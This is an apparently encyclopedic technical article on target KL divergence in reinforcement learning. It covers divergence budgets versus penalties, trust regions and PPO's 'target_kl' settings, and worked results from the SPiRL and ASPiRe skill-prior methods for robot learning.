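# Target KL divergence in reinforcement learning: how far a learner may move from a reference policy

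## What a divergence budget is and how it is enforced

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or learner, acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. A robot arm might receive a reward of 1 for putting a kettle on a stove and 0 for anything else. A language model's reward might be the score that a second model gives its answer. The learner's policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the actions are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Training aims to produce a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the total reward over an attempt.

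A learner finds out about an action only by trying it, so its policy has to stay partly random during training. This exploration works badly when rewards are rare. If a robot arm gets no reward until the kettle is on the stove, random joint movements will almost never produce a reward, and the learner will have almost nothing to learn from.

Many projects begin with a policy that already behaves sensibly, such as a model of how people moved a robot arm in old recordings, or a language model pretrained on text. This reference policy, π_ref, stays fixed, though some methods update it occasionally. Training limits how far the learner may move from it, and this limit is the divergence budget, or target divergence, δ. A small budget keeps the learner close to sensible behaviour but may rule out the behaviour that solves the task. With a large budget, the learner loses the reference's guidance.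 Because the measured reward is often only a proxy for what people want, a learner far from the reference may also find outputs that score well but are bad.

### Measuring the divergence

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the learner from the reference:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The sum runs over all options y, which may be single actions or whole sequences of actions. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between an option's probability under the learner and its probability under the reference, with options drawn from the learner's policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. At 1 nat, the learner's choices are on geometric average e ≈ 2.7 times as likely under its own policy as under the reference. Training code usually estimates the divergence from samples,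 because a language model has too many possible answers to list.

KL divergence is not a true distance, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, although people often call it "KL distance". One reason is that its value can change when the two policies swap places. Suppose the reference picks the correct option 10% of the time and the learner always picks it. Every draw from the learner is then ten times as likely under the learner as under the reference, so KL(π‖π_ref) is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. In the opposite order, the divergence is infinite because the reference often picks options that the learner never does.

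With the learner first, the KL divergence therefore heavily penalises favouring outputs that are unlikely under the reference, but only lightly penalises abandoning outputs that are likely under it. A learner can drop half of the reference's probability mass with a divergence of only ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. Lambert calls this tendency mode seeking. The learner can settle on one kind of good output and neglect the others, so a KL budget only weakly guarantees variety.

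The only options that every finite budget rules out are those the reference policy gives zero probability, because any use of them makes the divergence infinite. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that language models rarely give a token exactly zero probability, although the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small. But the divergence needed to make an answer certain grows only with the logarithm of its inverse probability under the reference, so a one-in-a-million answer requires 13.8 nats.

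The total divergence over a sequence of decisions is the sum of the divergences at each decision, averaged over the situations the learner reaches. A budget in nats means little unless it is clear what it covers. Ten nats for a 200-token answer averages 0.05 nats per token, whereas ten nats for every token would be hardly any limit.

### A budget or a price

A limit on divergence can take two forms. One is a constraint:

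maximise E[r] subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ δ

where E[r] is the expected reward under the learner's policy. The other is a penalty:

maximise E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The penalty coefficient β is the amount of reward deducted per nat of divergence from the reference policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes it as setting how much reward is needed to justify a given departure from that policy.

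The method of Lagrange multipliers connects the two. To solve the constrained problem, attach a multiplier β ≥ 0 to the constraint and maximise

E[r] − β (KL(π‖π_ref) − δ)

The term βδ does not depend on the policy, so for any given β the best policy is the one that solves the penalised problem. If the budget binds, the right value of the multiplier β is the one at which the best policy has a divergence of exactly δ. If the learner can reach the highest possible reward without using the whole budget, β is zero and the limit has no effect. The right β also equals the rate, per nat, at which the highest achievable expected reward rises with the budget. This rate falls as the budget grows.

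Zhao derives the best policy itself in a few lines. The probabilities have to sum to one, which calls for another multiplier, λ. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β (ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

so the log ratio of the two policies is r(y)/β plus a constant. Exponentiating gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Each option keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. When β is very large the factor is nearly the same for every option and the learner stays at the reference. When β approaches zero the learner puts everything on the best-rewarded options among those the reference can produce at all.

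The formula applies to a single choice or to a complete output with a single score. In a task with many steps and chance events between them, the long-run value of each action replaces r. A learner can also have several reference policies. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (2022) sets a separate divergence budget for each one, with its own multiplier. The optimal policy is then a weighted geometric average of the reference policies, multiplied by exp(A/Λ), where A is an action's advantage (how much better it is than the policy's average) and Λ is the sum of the multipliers. Λ replaces β, and reference policies with larger multipliers get more weight in the average.

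A neural network can rarely match π* exactly, so training approximates it. One approach subtracts the penalty from the reward and runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the result. Another uses the formula to compute the improved policy at sampled situations, then fits the network to it by supervised learning, as the recommendation system does. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists several such methods for learning from recorded data.

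### The optimum as a Bayesian update

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in light of evidence. The reference is the prior, exp(r/β) is the weight of the evidence, and π* is the posterior. In the earlier single-decision example, the reference has a 10% chance of choosing correctly, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. If a correct choice has a reward of 1, a wrong one has a reward of 0, and β is one third, the evidence multiplies those odds by e³, about 20. The posterior odds are then 20 to 9, a probability of about 69%.

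Korbak and colleagues show that π* can be read as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior. If the reward is never positive, exp(r(x)) lies between 0 and 1 and can be treated as the probability that a text x is acceptable. For example, if r is the logarithm of the probability that the text is inoffensive, then exp(r) is that probability. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of texts from the reference, given that they are inoffensive, and this is π* with β set to 1. They also show that maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising KL(π‖π*), the learner's divergence from that posterior. Training with a KL penalty therefore approximates a posterior that would take too much computation to calculate exactly.

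They use this to explain the penalty's purpose. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. This would happen even with a perfect reward and complete exploration, so the collapse is a separate problem from a flawed reward. They cite experiments in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which maximising reward alone made outputs less fluent or less varied. They conclude that the method succeeds because of the divergence term, not because it maximises reward.

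That conclusion is most persuasive for open-ended writing, where a model that always produced the same text would be useless. It is less persuasive when only one answer is right. Korbak and colleagues partly grant this for tasks like translation, but argue that a full distribution still helps there because it lets users measure the model's uncertainty. They also acknowledge that the Bayesian view, which identifies the best policy for a given β, so far gives little guidance on choosing β and similar settings.

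### What stays fixed and what varies

At the exact optimum, a divergence budget and the matching penalty coefficient β produce the same policy. In practice they behave differently because nobody knows the matching coefficient in advance. The table shows this difference for the single decision. It keeps β at one third and changes only the reward for a correct choice; the last column gives the value of β that would have held the divergence at 1 nat.

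| Reward for a correct choice | Chance of a correct choice at β = 1/3 | Divergence at β = 1/3 | β that gives 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.20 nats | about 0.17 |
| 1 | 69% | 1.0 nats | about 0.33 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.15 nats | about 0.67 |

The task is the same in every row except for the units of reward, and a fourfold change in those units changes the divergence more than tenfold. Anyone who copies β from one project to another, or switches to a reward model that scores on a wider scale, unintentionally gets a different amount of movement. Random seeds have a similar effect. One run may find a rewarding strategy early and move far from the reference, while another with the same β finds no strategy whose reward outweighs the penalty and stays close to it.

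When δ is fixed, the divergence stays near its target and the penalty coefficient β varies, usually under a feedback rule that raises β when the measured divergence is too high and lowers it when it is too low. Both robot-learning and language-model projects use such rules. The drawback is that a budget ignores whether moving away from the reference policy is worthwhile. With a fixed β, the learner moves only where the reward justifies it, but a controller with a target keeps lowering β until the learner has moved, even if the only gains left are tiny or come from noise in the reward.

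### A task with five decisions

To see how much a learner can improve within a given number of nats, consider a longer task that requires five correct decisions in a row, with 100 options at each. Suppose the reference policy gives the correct option a probability of 0.1 every time, ten times the probability under random choice.

Certain success costs 2.3 nats per decision, or 11.5 in all. Now impose a cap of 1 nat per decision. The best a learner can do with it is to raise the probability p of the correct option and leave the wrong ones in their old proportions, which gives the equation

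p ln (p/0.1) + (1 − p) ln ((1 − p)/0.9) = 1

The solution is p ≈ 0.69. Five such decisions all succeed about 16% of the time, and further training cannot raise that rate while the cap is in place. If the task needs ten decisions, the maximum falls to about 2.4%, so a cap that seems loose at each step can severely limit success on a long task.

The quality of the reference matters as much as the size of the cap. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the extreme case of a uniform reference, where staying close in KL can hurt performance because the best policy may need to put all its probability on one action. With 100 equally likely options, always choosing the best one requires a divergence of 4.6 nats per decision. A cap of 1 nat per decision limits the chance of choosing it to about 36% each time, and to about 0.6% for all of five decisions.

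It also matters whether the cap applies to each decision or to the whole attempt. Suppose the learner has the same 5 nats in total, can divide them among decisions as it likes, and can tell when it has made a mistake. After a mistake the attempt has already failed, so the learner can go back to copying the reference, which adds no divergence and leaves more for attempts that are still going well. The best policy now gets the first decision right about 55% of the time and, when the first is right, the second about 92% of the time. If it keeps making the right decisions, it gets later ones right even more often. It succeeds in about 49% of attempts, three times as many as under the cap on each decision, and its expected divergence is still no more than 5 nats.

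The limit is useful early in training, before the learner has learned which choices succeed, because it keeps the learner near the reference. A learner that chooses blindly among 100 options gets all five decisions right once in 10^10 attempts, which would take more than a thousand years at a thousand attempts an hour. The reference, which has a 10% chance of choosing correctly at each decision, succeeds once in 10^5 attempts, or roughly every 100 hours. Small movements in the right direction then raise the success rate quickly. Doubling the chance of a correct option from 10% to 20% uses only 0.04 nats per decision and makes complete successes 32 times as common.

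The limit caps the return the learner can attain, but it also shapes the experience the learner collects, which can help it find a solution. Until the learner receives a reward, the penalised objective is highest at the reference policy, so a penalty keeps the learner near the reference's success rate of one in 100,000 and stops it from drifting towards something worse. Once successes are common, the learner needs this help less, but the limit still caps its return. When a tightly limited learner fails, either effect could be responsible. If it found the solution but could not make it reliable, the budget was too small, but if it never found the solution, a larger budget might have made matters worse.

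### Limits on each update

Reinforcement learning software often contains another KL limit, called a trust region, that is easy to mistake for a divergence budget. A trust region limits how far one update may move the policy from the version immediately before it. This is useful because the learner estimates which changes would help from a batch of experience collected with its current policy, and those estimates become unreliable once the policy has changed enough to reach different situations.

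Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) proved in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* that a new policy's true return is at least the estimate from the old data minus a penalty. The penalty is the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any situation, multiplied by 4εγ/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest advantage and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much each later step counts. At a common setting of γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 39,600 times ε. A penalty that large permits only tiny steps, so their method, TRPO, instead limits the average divergence at each update. They too call the limit δ, but it bounds KL(π_old‖π_new), with the older policy first, and it resets at every update.

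Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a simpler successor to trust region policy optimization that later became a standard algorithm for training language models. It collects a batch with the current policy, estimates the advantage of each action, and makes several passes over the batch, raising the probability of actions that did better than average and lowering that of actions that did worse. The usual version limits the step by clipping the objective, so that it stops increasing once an action's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%, in the direction its advantage favours. The learner then discards the batch and collects another.

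Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compared clipping with KL penalties on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With no limit, the average score was −0.39, worse than acting at random. Clipping at 20% scored 0.82. A fixed penalty on divergence from the previous policy scored between 0.62 and 0.72, depending on its coefficient, β. They also tested an adaptive penalty, whose coefficient doubled when an update's divergence was more than 1.5 times the target and halved when it was less than the target divided by 1.5. This scored between 0.68 and 0.74, with the best result at a target of 0.01 nats per update. All of these limits did far better than none, but the 0.02 difference between the best fixed and adaptive penalties is too small, on 21 runs,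 to show which is better.

Lazić, Hao and colleagues (2021) showed in *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* that policy iteration with a KL constraint between successive policies may fail to converge, even on simple problems where each step has an exact solution, and that its total loss relative to the best policy can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In their experiments, using a penalty instead of a constraint avoided some of these problems. One reason may be that multiplying all the estimated advantages by a thousandth leaves the constrained solution unchanged, so an update takes its full step even when the differences between advantages are mostly noise.

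A trust region does not limit the total distance from where training began. When small steps go in the same direction, the total divergence exceeds the sum of their individual divergences, because KL grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. For the earlier option with a 10% chance, ten updates of 0.01 nats each, all in its favour, raise its probability above 70%, which is just over 1 nat from the start. A learner could therefore stay within an apparently strict limit at every update and still use up the whole budget of the earlier example in ten updates.

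Software adds to the confusion because the setting `target_kl` has two meanings. In OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a teaching guide with code, it is a threshold on the divergence between the new policy and the old one, 0.01 by default, and training on the current batch stops when the divergence exceeds it. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo* uses the name in the same way, but stops at 1.5 times the target and leaves the check off by default. In verl, a library for training language models, `target_kl` is the target for a controller that adjusts the penalty coefficient. verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* documentation explains that this penalty applies to distance from a reference policy and is separate from the clipping of each update.

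A value that suits one setting can be badly wrong in the other. For a single update, 0.01 nats is ordinary. As a budget for a language model's complete answers, it would barely let the model change, because the probability of any kind of answer could move at most about 7 percentage points from its value under the reference.

Language-model training can apply both limits, with clipping against the previous policy and a penalty against the reference. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation lists separate measurements for the divergence between consecutive policies and the divergence from the reference, and warns that they are not the same. Either limit can also be absent. By default, verl clips at 20% but leaves its reference penalties off, so a user who accepts the defaults trains with a limit on each step but no budget for total movement away from the reference.

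## SPiRL: a robot learner held near a learned skill prior

SPiRL, short for Skill-Prior RL, is a method for teaching a simulated robot a new task using recordings of other tasks. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors* (Pertsch, Lee and Lim, 2020) introduced both the method and the target divergence that later work on robot skills took up. The reference policy is a model, learned from the recordings, of what a sensible agent tends to do next in a given situation. The recordings contain no rewards or task labels, and they need not include the new task.

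### Learning skills and a prior over them

SPiRL learns from the recordings alone before the robot attempts the new task. It defines a skill as ten consecutive actions. For a kitchen robot whose actions each consist of nine numbers (seven joint velocities and two for the gripper), a skill is a list of 90 numbers. An encoder network compresses each list into a Gaussian distribution over points in a 10-dimensional space, the skill embedding, and a decoder network turns any point z in that space back into ten actions. Training favours accurate reconstruction and adds a small penalty for divergence from a standard Gaussian. The penalty keeps the points close together, so that points between two recorded skills tend to decode to usable actions.

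A third network, the skill prior, takes the current state and outputs a Gaussian over z, with a mean and a standard deviation for each of the ten dimensions. If the gripper is holding a kettle, the prior should assign high probability to skills that lift or move it and low probability to sweeping motions.

SPiRL trains the prior by minimising KL(q‖p), where q is the encoder's distribution for a recorded skill and p is the prior. Because q comes first, the penalty is large when the prior gives a recorded skill low probability, so the prior spreads out to cover all the skills recorded in similar states. The later reinforcement learning puts the learner's policy first, which makes the penalty mode seeking. A single Gaussian can cover two distinct options only by also covering the space between them. Pertsch and colleagues tried more flexible distributions, including mixtures of Gaussians, but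 found that simple Gaussians worked equally well.

### From an entropy bonus to a skill prior

On the new task, the learner chooses skills instead of single actions. Every ten steps, its policy π(z|s) picks a point z, which the decoder turns into ten actions. The robot carries them out, and the learner receives the sum of the ten rewards.

The learning algorithm is a modified version of Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) describe in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*. SAC trains two kinds of network. The critic estimates the long-run value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s, and the actor, which is the policy, shifts towards actions with high estimates. Both learn from a store of past experience, so they can reuse each interaction many times. SAC also pays the learner a bonus for acting randomly:

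maximise E[Σ (r + α H(π))]

Here H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a) is the policy's entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, and α sets the size of the bonus.

This bonus is a KL penalty in another form. Suppose there are N possible actions, and let U be the uniform policy, which gives each of them probability 1/N. Then

KL(π‖U) = Σ π(a) ln [π(a) / (1/N)] = ln N − H(π)

Since ln N is constant, raising a policy's entropy by one nat lowers its KL divergence from the uniform policy by one nat. (For continuous actions in a bounded range, the logarithm of the range's volume replaces ln N.) Ordinary SAC therefore already has a reference policy, but it is the uniform policy, which favors no action over another.

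SPiRL replaces the uniform policy with the skill prior:

maximise E[Σ (r̃ − α KL(π(z|s)‖p(z|s)))]

where r̃ is the reward over ten steps. The coefficient α does the job that β did in the previous section. SPiRL also subtracts the penalty inside the critic's estimates of future value, so a skill gets a lower estimate if it leads to states where the learner will have to depart from the prior.

### How α follows the target

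Like β, α has to suit the size of the rewards, which also changes as the policy improves. For this reason Haarnoja and colleagues set a target for the entropy and let α adjust itself. Pertsch and colleagues do the same with divergence. In their appendix they start from a constrained problem:

maximise E[Σ r] subject to KL(π‖p) ≤ δ at every step

Attaching α as a Lagrange multiplier gives

min over α ≥ 0 of max over π of E[Σ (r + α (δ − KL(π‖p)))]

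Training alternates between the two halves of this problem. With α fixed, the learner improves its policy on the penalised reward. With the policy fixed, the only part that depends on α is α(δ − KL), whose slope is δ − KL. A small step downhill, of size λ, gives the update

α ← α + λ (KL − δ), but never below zero

Suppose the target δ is 5 nats. If the measured divergence is 7, α rises and the next policy updates pull the learner back towards the prior. If the divergence is 3, α falls, and if α reaches zero the penalty disappears. No term pushes the learner away from the prior when the divergence is below δ, so δ is an upper limit. The paper's pseudocode has the wrong sign in the updates for both α and the policy. Anyone who copied it literally would weaken the penalty whenever the divergence was above δ.

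The learner's divergence from the prior will usually rise to the target δ. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that the best policy in a fully observed task is deterministic, so they expect entropy to fall to the minimum they allow. The same reasoning applies to SPiRL. A policy that always picks exactly the same z has infinite divergence from a Gaussian prior, so once the learner knows which skills work best, it gains reward by narrowing its choices until the divergence reaches δ.

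The ceiling also matters before the learner has found any reward. SPiRL starts the policy as a copy of the prior, so the divergence is zero and α begins to fall immediately. Errors in the critic's early estimates can then move the policy, in principle by as much as δ, before it has learned anything useful. This is a reason to prefer a small δ when rewards are rare.

The appendix states the limit for every step, but SPiRL uses a single α for all states and adjusts it on batches of stored experience, so it controls only the average divergence. A learner could diverge by 20 nats at a doorway where one particular move is essential and by almost none in the corridor that follows. In the earlier example of five decisions, being free to divide the budget this way tripled the success rate.

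### The size of 1 nat and 5 nats

Pertsch and colleagues tuned δ by hand for each environment. They settled on 1 for a maze and 5 for two robot manipulation tasks. These figures apply to one choice of skill, which covers ten steps of action. For two Gaussians, the divergence in each dimension is

ln (σ_p/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ_p)²] / (2σ_p²) − 1/2

where μ and σ are the policy's mean and standard deviation and μ_p and σ_p are the prior's. The total is the sum over the ten dimensions.

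With 5 nats, the learner can shift its mean by one of the prior's standard deviations in each of the ten dimensions, or keep the mean and narrow its spread to about 40% of the prior's. With 1 nat, it can shift by 0.45 standard deviations in each dimension or narrow its spread to about 70%. At either setting, the policy stays noticeably random on average. The robot's behaviour may change less than one would expect from these figures, because different points can decode to similar actions.

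Over a whole attempt, though, the allowance is large. An attempt of 200 steps has 20 choices of skill, so a target of 5 nats per choice permits 100 nats in total. With that allowance, the learner could always follow a sequence of skills that the prior would produce about once in 10^43 attempts.

The difference between the two targets fits the tasks. In a maze, a prior that avoids walls already provides most of the behavior needed, and choosing one of three equally likely exits adds only ln 3, or about 1.1 nats, of KL divergence. Manipulation probably needs more precise choices. But Pertsch and colleagues report no results for other targets, so their experiments do not show how much the choice of δ matters. Later work on ASPiRe addresses that question.

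### Results on three tasks

In each experiment the new task was larger than anything in the recordings or combined its parts in a new way.

| Task | Recordings | New task | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 85,000 routes through small random mazes, from a planning program | Reach a fixed goal in a maze four times larger, with a reward only near the goal | 1 |
| Block stacking | 37,000 sequences with five blocks, from a noisy script | Stack as many of eleven blocks as possible | 5 |
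| Kitchen | 400 sequences from people steering a robot arm, each with four manipulations | Open the microwave, move the kettle, turn on a burner and switch on the light, a combination not in the recordings | 5 |

Pertsch and colleagues compared SPiRL with four alternatives, using three random seeds:

- SAC with no recordings
- a policy that first imitated the recordings and then continued with SAC
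- a learner with a KL penalty towards a prior over single actions
- a learner that chose among the same skills as SPiRL but had no skill prior

In the maze, only SPiRL ever reached the goal. In block stacking it averaged 3.5 blocks, against 1.5 for the best alternative. In the kitchen runs that Pertsch and colleagues illustrate, SPiRL completed all four manipulations, the learner with a single-action prior completed two, and the learner with unguided skills got stuck after one.

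On the manipulation tasks, learning with skills but no prior worked no better than learning from scratch, and sometimes worse. A large library contains many skills that are useless in the current state, and a learner that samples evenly spends most of its time on those. Pertsch and colleagues show this by letting each method explore the maze for a million steps without learning. Skills drawn from the prior took the agent through doorways and along hallways into much of the maze, while evenly sampled skills often ended in collisions. The agent also explored much less of the maze with the single-action prior, which suggests that a prior guides exploration better when it applies to whole movements than when it applies to one action at a time.

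The length of a skill mattered too. In block stacking, Pertsch and colleagues tried skills of 3, 10 and 30 actions. The shortest left the learner with too many decisions, and the longest slowed learning because there were more possible skills to explore. They also tried embeddings with 2, 10 and 30 dimensions. The embedding space had to be large enough to hold a variety of skills, but more dimensions than that made little difference. They attribute this to the prior, which confines exploration to the relevant part of the space however many dimensions it has.

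The prior does not depend on the new task, so the same prior can be used for several tasks. In the maze, Pertsch and colleagues used one prior to train three learners, each with a different goal, and all three ended with success rates of about 100%.

### Why the starting point is not enough

Pertsch and colleagues tested a simpler way to use the prior. They initialized the policy with the prior's weights and then trained it with ordinary SAC. The policy quickly drifted away from the prior, and learning slowed substantially.

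The drift occurs because maximizing entropy is equivalent to minimizing KL divergence from the uniform policy. Ordinary SAC therefore rewards the learner for moving towards the uniform policy and away from the skills the prior favours, even when this doesn't help with the task. The experiment shows that the learned prior is a better reference than the uniform policy throughout training. It does not show what would happen without a pull towards either one, because the entropy bonus was always present.

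The opposite experiment kept the penalty but started the policy from random weights. Learning was slower and less stable, partly because estimates of the divergence from samples were inaccurate while the policy was still far from the prior. Both distributions are Gaussian, so Pertsch and colleagues could avoid this problem by calculating the divergence exactly.

The second problem was a local optimum in which the learner matched the prior on a small set of states and did not explore beyond them. The penalty counts divergence only in states from the learner's experience, so a policy can satisfy it perfectly while staying in one corner of a maze. The penalty also does not correct the policy's behaviour in rooms it never enters, even if that behaviour is nothing like the prior's.

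To help randomly initialised policies, the researchers drew every skill from the prior for the first 500,000 steps, then gradually handed control to the policy over the next 500,000. These policies could then solve the tasks too, though policies that began as copies of the prior learned faster even without this help. A low divergence therefore helps exploration only if the learner measures it across the states that the prior would reach.

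### How good the prior has to be

Pertsch and colleagues also trained priors on worse recordings. For block stacking, they mixed part of the good data with sequences of random actions.

| Share of random data | Blocks stacked |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 75% | 1.0 |

The SPiRL paper describes the result at 50% as good performance. That result beats the 1.5 blocks of the best alternative, which had only good data, but it is still a loss of more than 40%. At 75%, SPiRL does worse than that alternative.

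The limit on divergence probably does not explain the loss. If half the data is random and the prior represents the mixture exactly, each useful skill is half as likely as before. The learner can make up for that with ln 2, or about 0.7 nats of divergence per choice, a small part of the 5-nat limit. The effect on exploration is much larger, because a stack that takes six useful skills in a row becomes 64 times less likely under the prior. The mixed datasets also had fewer good examples, and a single Gaussian has to widen to cover random movements, so the real prior was probably worse than this calculation assumes.

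Clumsy but goal-directed recordings did less harm. In the maze, Pertsch and colleagues replaced the planner's routes with those of an imitation policy that hit walls 2.5 times per route on average. The resulting prior led to less exploration, but the learner still reached a distant goal 100% of the time after fewer than a million steps. A learner without the prior had not reached it after three million.

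SPiRL can also struggle when the recordings are good but don't match the new task. Pertsch, Lee and colleagues (2021) examined this in *Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skills*, which extends SPiRL with demonstrations of the new task. They tested SPiRL on two kitchen tasks. It efficiently learned the one that followed an order of manipulations common in the recordings. The other required the arm to go from the microwave to the light switch, a transition that the recordings almost never contained. SPiRL struggled with this task because it could not earn the reward while staying close to the prior. They also note that the kitchen task in the 2020 experiments was well aligned with its recordings, so SPiRL's original success there came under favourable conditions.

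The same follow-up kept a target divergence from the skill prior only in the maze, again at 1 nat. For the kitchen and an office-cleaning task, a constant α of 0.1 gave the best results. This is weak evidence against using a target for manipulation, because the new method also had a second reference policy, learned from the demonstrations, and a different decoder. The original decoder fixes all ten actions in advance, while the new one uses the robot's state at every step. In the kitchen, the new decoder completed manipulations more reliably when the researchers sampled skills directly from the prior. The example commands in Pertsch and colleagues' published SPiRL code now use the new decoder.

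In *Leveraging Skills from Unlabeled Prior Data for Efficient Online Exploration*, Wilcoxson, Li and colleagues (2024) found a case in which staying close to a skill prior did not help. Like SPiRL, their method learns skills from recordings, but it also gives the learner a bonus for novelty and continues to train on the old recordings, using optimistic estimates of the rewards they would have earned. They compared SPiRL's KL term with an ordinary entropy bonus on three mazes with a simulated walking robot. The entropy version learned at least as fast at the start and finished higher on all three.

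They suggest that the KL version explored poorly without an entropy bonus, and that the prior may have held the policy back. Their sweep favours the first explanation. Targets of 5, 10, 20 and 50 nats made little difference on one of the mazes, but if the limit had been the obstacle, raising it tenfold should have helped. The result does not contradict SPiRL's drift experiment, in which only the prior guided exploration.

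In the kitchen environment, Wilcoxson and colleagues found the KL term unstable because the prior's standard deviation was very small at some states. Between two Gaussians, the KL divergence due to a shift in the mean grows with the square of the shift divided by the prior's variance. If the prior has a standard deviation of 0.01 in one dimension, moving the mean by 0.1 adds 50 nats, ten times SPiRL's target for a choice of skill. A few such states can dominate the average that controls α, and so strengthen the penalty at all other states.

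## ASPiRe: what happened when the target was varied

Xu, Veloso and Song (2022) trained a learner similar to SPiRL at several target divergences and found that the choice of target mattered a great deal. Their method, ASPiRe (Adaptive Skill Prior for RL), also gives the learner several skill priors at once, which changes what the learner can do with each nat of divergence it is allowed.

### Several priors under one target

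SPiRL trains one prior on all its recordings. Xu and colleagues argue that if the recordings come from different tasks, this prior can become an average of behaviours that suits none of the tasks. ASPiRe needs recordings that people have already sorted by task, and it trains a separate prior on each set. For a maze with obstacles, one prior covers navigation and another covers avoiding obstacles. All the priors share one skill embedding, in which each skill spans ten actions and is represented in ten dimensions, as in SPiRL.

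On the new task the learner maximises

E[Σ (r − α Σᵢ wᵢ(s) KL(π‖pᵢ))]

where pᵢ is the i-th prior and wᵢ(s) is its weight in state s. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A single α follows a single target δ as in SPiRL, but the rule now compares δ with the weighted sum of divergences.

A small network sets the weights. During training, ASPiRe draws 20 skills from the combined prior, estimates each skill's value with the critic, and shifts the weights towards combinations that give higher estimates. The critic is unreliable at first, so an extra penalty keeps the weights nearly equal and then fades. In the maze episode that Xu and colleagues plot, the navigation prior has nearly all the weight until an obstacle comes into view, and then the two priors share it.

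The weighted penalty pulls the learner towards a composite prior:

p_c(z) = Πᵢ pᵢ(z)^wᵢ / Z

This is a weighted geometric average, like the one in the video recommendation system described earlier. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (2026) uses its older name, the logarithmic opinion pool, and shows that no other distribution does as well on the corresponding weighted objective.

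When the priors are Gaussian, the narrower one in each dimension has more influence, so two priors can guide the same movement at the same time. Suppose the navigation and avoidance priors have equal weights, and in one dimension their standard deviations are 1 and 0.2. The composite prior's mean then lies 96% of the way towards the avoidance prior's mean. In a dimension where the navigation prior is narrower, the composite mean lies closer to the navigation prior's mean.

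### Disagreement uses up part of the budget

The weighted sum of divergences is larger than the learner's divergence from the composite prior. Because the weights add up to 1,

Σᵢ wᵢ KL(π‖pᵢ) = KL(π‖p_c) + D, where D = −ln Z

D is zero when the priors with positive weight are identical and grows as they move apart. For two Gaussian priors with the same spread and equal weights, D is d²/8 in each dimension, where d is the distance between their means in standard deviations. If the means are two standard deviations apart in all ten dimensions, D is 5 nats. With a target of 12 nats, the learner can then move only 7 nats from the composite prior.

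*MORAL* (2022), a method for combining several learned reward functions, uses the same algebra and drops the leftover term because it does not depend on the policy. ASPiRe's policy update can ignore D for the same reason, but its update for α cannot, because it compares the whole sum with δ. If D alone exceeds δ on average, no policy can meet the target. The coefficient α then keeps rising until the learner does little more than copy the composite prior.

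ASPiRe's target therefore has a minimum workable value, set by how much the priors disagree in the states the learner visits. Xu and colleagues do not report that disagreement, but it should be largest where several priors share the weight, such as near an obstacle, and it is zero where one prior has all the weight.

### The sweep

Xu and colleagues varied δ in two environments. In Point Maze, a point must reach a goal in a maze without touching obstacles, and the start, goal and obstacles change every episode. In Ant Maze, a simulated four-legged robot must push a box through a maze to a goal without hitting an obstacle, in one of six arrangements. Both environments reward only reaching the goal and penalize only collisions. Point Maze has two priors, for navigation and avoidance, and Ant Maze adds a third for pushing.

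The last two columns of the table convert each target into movement away from a Gaussian prior in ten dimensions, using the formula from the SPiRL section. The calculation assumes that the priors agree, so the values are the most movement each target could allow.

| Environment | δ (nats) | Result | Shift of the mean in every dimension, same spread | Remaining spread, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
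| Point Maze | 6 | Performance dropped significantly | 1.1 standard deviations | 35% |
| Point Maze | 12 (chosen) | Best performance | 1.5 | 19% |
| Point Maze | 18 | As good as 12 | 1.9 | 10% |
| Point Maze | 32 | Learned inefficiently | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| Ant Maze | 10 | Performance dropped significantly | 1.4 | 23% |
| Ant Maze | 20 (chosen) | High success rate | 2.0 | 8% |
| Ant Maze | 50 | Learned inefficiently | 3.2 | 0.4% |

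A range of targets reached the same best performance in Ant Maze, too. Xu and colleagues chose a target of 15 for a third environment, Ant Push, where the robot pushes a box past an obstacle with no maze around it. They published the sweep only as learning curves, so readers can see which targets did poorly but can't get exact final success rates.

If the policy keeps the prior's spread, a divergence of δ lets its mean move by √(2δ/10) standard deviations in each of the ten dimensions. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) uses the same relationship to turn a KL limit around a human operator's actions into a limit on distance. Narrowing the spread to a tenth of the prior's also adds about 1.8 nats of divergence per dimension, or 18 nats across all ten, even if the mean doesn't move.

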